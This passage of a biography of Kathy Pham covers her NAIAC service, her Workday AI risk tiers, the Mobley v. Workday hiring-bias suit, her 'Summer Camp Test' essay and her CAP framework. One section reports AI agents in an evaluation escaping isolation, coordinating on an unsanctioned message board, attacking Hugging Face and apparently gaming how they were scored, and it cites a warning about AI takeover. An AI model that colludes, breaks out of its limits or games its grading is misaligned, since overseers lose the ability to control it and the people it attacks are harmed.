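The committee issued a statement supporting the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Many other people were pressing the White House for similar measures, so the committee's support doesn't show that its advice shaped the order.

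NAIAC continued after Pham left. In May 2024, NAIAC (2024) described five working groups, on education, international collaboration, the future of AI, safety and rights, and work, and a subcommittee on law enforcement. In October 2024, it produced records of discussions about American workers and about human rights. By January 2025, the record on American workers was no longer online, and NAIAC (2025) directed readers of its document archive to ask NIST for a copy.

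NAIAC (2025) began preparing advice for the new government in *NAIAC Insights for the Administration of President Donald J. Trump*, a draft dated 22 January 2025. By then Trump had revoked the order the committee had endorsed. The first members' terms were due to end that spring unless the commerce secretary renewed them. It is unclear whether the committee finished the draft or was still meeting in late 2026.

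### From the committee to Workday

In autumn 2023 Pham joined Workday, which sells software for managing staff and company finances, as a vice-president working on AI. Workday's co-president, Sayan Chakraborty, was a member of NAIAC. In a May 2024 Tech Brew interview, *How Workday evaluates whether AI is up to a task*, she said his "very practical, honest approach" to AI had helped attract her to the company. She also wanted to work on a system that many employers rely on for staff and financial records.

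Moves like this raise a concern often called the revolving door. An official who hopes to work for a company may treat it gently without meaning to. Once hired, they bring contacts and a sense of how officials think, which competitors and campaign groups may lack. Federal ethics law deals with the clearest cases, such as by permanently barring former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific dispute or contract they worked on in office.

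There is a good case for letting people move between government and industry, though. The government struggles to hire technologists, and fewer would join if public service closed off later jobs in industry. Pham herself first went to Washington for what she thought would be a short break from Google. A company that employs former officials may also understand a rule's purpose better and follow it more carefully.

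Nothing in the public record suggests misconduct by Pham or Chakraborty. NAIAC awarded no contracts and punished nobody, so its staff had little to offer a future employer. The more realistic worry is that company executives on an advisory committee can make an impression on the people who run it over months of working together, a chance that small charities and groups of affected workers don't get without a seat.

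### Her view of regulation in 2024

Tech Brew also asked Pham what should come next in AI regulation. She answered with a rough comparison to the branches of government. She said the United States had executive orders, NIST's risk framework, and the FTC to enforce the law. Legislation "moves a bit slower", she said, and she mentioned the European Union's AI Act as a sign that America had work to do.

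The items on her list vary considerably in strength. A president can quickly cancel a predecessor's executive order. Companies can ignore the NIST framework because it is voluntary. The FTC can punish a company, but only under the general laws Congress has given it, and it has to prove its case if the company fights. These limits support her view that the gap was in legislation.

She proposed that people who understand the technology "come to the table" and help the government write laws, orders and guidance grounded in practice. She said Workday had a team working with lawmakers and had contributed to the NIST framework. She was speaking as an executive of a company that such rules would cover, when a growing number of laws dealt with AI in hiring.

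If legislators drafted a bill to regulate software that "makes" hiring decisions, for example, an engineer could usefully warn them that much of this software only suggests or ranks candidates and leaves the choice to a manager. But the definition they choose also determines which companies have to comply. Pham told Tech Brew that at Workday a person or the customer always makes the final decision. A law limited to fully automated decisions might therefore hardly affect Workday's products, while one that covered suggestions could affect them a great deal. Legislators need the engineer's warning, but they also need someone without a product to sell who can check it. Narechania made much the same point about the FTC.

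President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI (the most capable models). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

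## AI work in companies and her public views on AI

At Workday, Pham worked on AI for software that employers use to recruit, pay and review their staff. She was vice-president of AI and machine learning when she spoke to Tech Brew in 2024, and later vice-president of AI and Open Technology. Part of her job was to judge whether AI suited a given task in the company's personnel and hiring tools, and how risky it would be.

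Pham said some tasks don't need AI at all. A spreadsheet might be enough, or "two SQL joins in a database", meaning a short query that matches records from different tables. If a manager wants a list of staff whose safety training has expired, a query will produce it exactly, while a language model might miss a name. In TechRadar's *Things are getting a little bit scary*, she added that choosing the right tool avoids wasting energy.

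### Workday's four risk levels

Workday sorted possible uses of AI into low, medium, high and unacceptable risk, based partly on the NIST risk framework. Pham's example of low risk was scanning a receipt for an expense claim. If the software reads $18 as $81, the employee or an accountant can correct it.

Pham gave performance and pay as examples of high-risk areas. If a model summarising a year of feedback leaves out an employee's biggest project, she may lose a pay rise without learning why, and Pham pointed out that some people live from one paycheck to the next. Workday still allowed AI in uses rated high risk, but added further engineering, privacy and design safeguards.

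When Tech Brew asked what was too risky, Pham said Workday had decided early on not to make workplace surveillance technology, even though it might be able to. Unlike in her other examples, better accuracy would not solve the problem, because even an error-free surveillance tool would still monitor people. Surveillance can also be hard to separate from performance measurement, since software that scores employees by how many messages they send does both.

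Pham told TechRadar that a council of Workday executives, including the chief legal officer, discussed the company's uses of AI. She told Tech Brew that Workday held the data of about 10,000 customers in one cloud and could technically have trained models on nearly all of it, but let customers decide which data the company could use.

### Hiring and Mobley v. Workday

Pham's assurance that a person or the customer always makes the final hiring decision can be true even if nobody reads most of the applications. If 800 people apply for a job and a recruiter reads only the 50 applications that the software ranks highest, a person still chooses whom to hire, but the ranking has already ruled out the other 750 applicants.

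A lawsuit against Workday concerns this earlier stage. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

Workday argued that the federal laws against job discrimination did not apply to it because it was a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Those laws cover an employer's "agent" as well as the employer, and Lin held that Workday could be an agent if its customers had given it part of their traditional role in hiring, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had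 not adequately described Workday as an employment agency, because he had not shown that it finds workers for employers.

Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical. In it, a vendor secretly designs a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers buy it without knowing this. The employers have no intent to discriminate, so if the law also exempts the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Her ruling took Mobley's allegations as true, as courts do at that stage, so it decided whom he could sue but not whether Workday's tools had discriminated.

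The court rejected the claims that Workday meant to discriminate, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The remaining claims concern disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which Workday disputes. If most of a company's staff are under 40, a model that looks for similar people could mark down older applicants without anyone intending it.

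In Workday's *Trust by Design*, the company calls the claims false. It says that its AI does not make hiring decisions, that its designers did not build it to reject candidates automatically, and that they did not train it on characteristics such as race or age. But a model can pick up such characteristics indirectly. Mobley's CV listed his 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, which hints at his race, sex and age. His complaint also quotes Workday's website as promising to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". (To disposition a candidate is to record the outcome of their application.)

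Most of the main rulings since then have gone against Workday:

- In May 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar at this stage was low.
- In March 2026, she rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. The employment lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought this changed little, because courts had allowed such claims for years. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
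- In June 2026, she allowed claims under California law, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans, which the plaintiffs had added without permission.

The plaintiffs sought the results of Workday's own bias tests, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected them, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The company's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice. The privilege does not suggest that the results were bad, but it prevents outsiders from using them to check Workday's public statement that there is "no evidence" its AI harms protected groups.

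In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argued that for most members, there was no evidence its AI had scored or screened them. It also argued that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

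That comparison is weaker than it sounds because people who join a suit over rejections will mostly report rejections, whatever software the employer used. A better test would compare how often each group of employers rejected older and younger applicants, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include age. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

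The three disputed features are Candidate Skills Match, which compares an applicant's skills with a job; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits; and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024. None of the accounts of the case links Pham to these features, and Mobley sued months before she joined Workday. In her Tech Brew interview she described a different product, Skills Cloud, which suggests skills relevant to a piece of work.

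### The Summer Camp Test

Pham's best-known argument about AI came from trying to sign her three children up for summer camp. In February 2024 she published an opinion article in the business magazine Fortune, *Forget the Turing Test. AI needs to pass the Summer Camp Test* (Pham, 2024). It began with the spreadsheet she was using to fill the eight weeks of the school holidays. Parents often had to start six months ahead, and that day she had waited 47 minutes in an online queue just to reach a registration page.

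She then discussed the Turing test, the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. She wrote that ChatGPT had come close to passing and that technology leaders had begun to talk about AI bringing either utopia or catastrophe.

Pham's counterexample was planning summer camp. A parent has to find programmes with the right dates, places and prices, then work out where the children's friends are going, whether the atmosphere will suit them and who can share the driving. No assistant on the market could do all of this, and Pham noted that even the head of Google's assistant products had complained about it. She concluded that AI "isn't about to take over the world; it can't even solve summer camp", and wrote that people should start worrying when it could.

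Her second conclusion was that companies were designing AI assistants for office professionals, the people who needed them least. When Pham was growing up, her mother spoke limited English, knew little about technology and earned less than the minimum wage. She could have used an assistant for tasks like camp registration and had no time to wait in a 47-minute queue, but the tools still could not handle the difficult problems of people in her position. Pham wanted companies to build systems for real problems, from camp registration to drug research.

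The day before, she had published a related article with Reuters. According to the Berkman Klein Center, she argued in it that AI systems would reach their full potential only when a broader set of people built them.

### Does a dangerous AI need to plan summer camp?

Pham was right about the assistants of early 2024, but her conclusion about danger also assumes that an AI able to do great harm could organise a family's summer. An adult who can run a company can usually book a summer camp, because people's abilities tend to go together, but AI abilities are much less even. A program that finds flaws in other software could be dangerous even if it couldn't arrange a carpool.

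Camp is also difficult because even a very capable system could fail if it lacks the information or permission it needs. For example, another family's plans may exist only in a text message, and a camp's website may block automated visitors.

A stronger version of her argument is that taking over the world would presumably involve long plans, incomplete information and many uncooperative people, as planning a summer does on a smaller scale. An assistant that lost track of three children's schedules in 2024 was therefore unlikely to be able to take over the world that year. But this was evidence about the systems of the time and didn't show how quickly they would improve.

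AI agents improved quickly, and by late 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They had also done damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The break-in fell far short of taking over the world, but it showed that agents could do damage whether or not they could book a camp.

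It is unclear whether any of these agents would pass Pham's test, partly because she never set a pass mark. Finding suitable programmes and building a timetable should now be much easier for them, but reliability is still a problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right repeatedly and on close variants of a question.

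Small error rates add up over a summer. Three children with eight weeks each need 24 bookings. An agent that got each booking right 97 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all 24 right only about 48 percent of the time (0.97^24). An agent that checked its work would do better. Still, a parent might reasonably refuse to rely on an agent that a security team has good reason to fear, because the parent needs every booking to be right, while an attacker may need only one success.

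Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, takes the opposite view of the risk. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The Hugging Face attack fits this concern, since METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Christiano's three-year timeline is a personal forecast and could easily be wrong. But his argument does not depend on AI being good at everyday tasks, so it would not be refuted if AI failed the Summer Camp Test.

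Pham described a different danger in All Tech Is Human's *Kathy Pham profile interview*, from her later time at Workday. Asked which trends worried her most, she named the loss of human agency "at the very moments we most want to keep it". She said AI increasingly shapes what people watch, how they work and how they take part in public life, so that choices "can start to feel less like our own". This could happen without any AI seizing power, because people might gradually give up their choices for convenience.

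### Responsible technology champions

Pham told All Tech Is Human that the biggest obstacle to responsible technology is the language gap between disciplines. An ethics team may raise a concern that engineers cannot turn into a product change, and engineers may struggle to explain their own difficulties. She proposes putting a responsible technology "champion" inside each product team, as some companies already do for security.

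An ethics team might ask for a scheduling tool to be "fair to carers", which is too vague for an engineer to build. A champion who knows the product might suggest letting staff mark the hours when they collect children from school, and checking before release that those who do so don't get fewer shifts.

Workday has a similar programme, but TechRadar credits it to Kelly Trindle, the company's chief responsible AI officer. Like ethics training, champions are limited when the harmful feature is the one that makes the money.

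### Agents of Purpose

Pham's answer to the loss of agency is "Agents of Purpose", a phrase she used in the All Tech Is Human interview for AI systems that "amplify our intentions instead of overriding them". It is now also the name of her lab, and she is writing a book on its ideas. She has given a related talk, "Purposeful Agency", which TEDxNewEngland lists.

The lab's work builds on her CAP framework (Capability, Agency and Purpose), which the Harvard Kennedy School summarises as three questions: what AI can do, what people should still choose to do themselves, and why. Pham told All Tech Is Human that people sometimes want to hand over control to get help, and sometimes want to keep it because they find purpose in the task. For example, few parents would want to wait in the 47-minute queue themselves, but some might want to choose the camp with their child.

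Her talk "Should AI Read Bedtime Stories to Our Kids?" raises a harder question than whether software can read aloud, which it can do for as long as a child wants to listen. In *AI Can Read to Our Children. That Doesn’t Mean It Should*, Tapp Jaksa (2026) describes homes where children already fall asleep to a smart speaker, and argues that AI can simulate the sound of warmth but does not experience it.

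When considering agency, a parent would ask which parts of the evening they want to keep for themselves. They might let the software suggest a book but do the reading themselves. That depends on the story's purpose. If it is mainly a chance to be together, having a speaker read it would undermine that. If the parent wants the child to hear English, as Pham's mother might have, but does not speak it well, the software could read the story in English. Parent and child could listen together and talk about it in their own language.

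The framework does not settle whose purpose counts when a tired parent wants quiet and the child wants the parent to read. It also doesn't help much when a parent who works nights may have to choose between a speaker and no story. Better working hours would help that family more than a better way of thinking about AI. Nor does the framework give a way to measure what a child loses if a machine does the reading. That would require research on children.

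CAP works best when the person who chooses the tool also lives with the result. In hiring, the recruiter chooses the software, but the applicant lives with the result. An employer could answer all three questions carefully, decide that its staff find no purpose in reading CVs, and leave an applicant like Mobley no better off. Pham's earlier project, ai-in-the-loop, dealt with this problem more directly by starting with the people a system would affect.

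### ReviveHealth

On 28 May 2026, ReviveHealth announced that it had appointed Pham as head of AI. The Florida-based company, also known as Revive, sells employers a subscription that gives their staff primary and urgent care, mental health services and prescriptions, alongside ordinary insurance. Pham was to guide its AI strategy and work with a growing team in Boston. The first projects included helping patients find the right care and helping clinicians coordinate it. The job brought her back to healthcare, where she had started her career. She said AI could improve how people find their way through healthcare only if companies fitted it into "real systems of care".

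It is unclear whether she still has the job. Harvard's two pages still differed in November 2026, with only the Kennedy School's listing the job as past. Mind the Product, which runs conferences for product managers, listed it as current on its page for her appearance in Chicago on 7 October. She has probably left, because biographies often go out of date but seldom list a current job as past. If so, she stayed for about six months at most.
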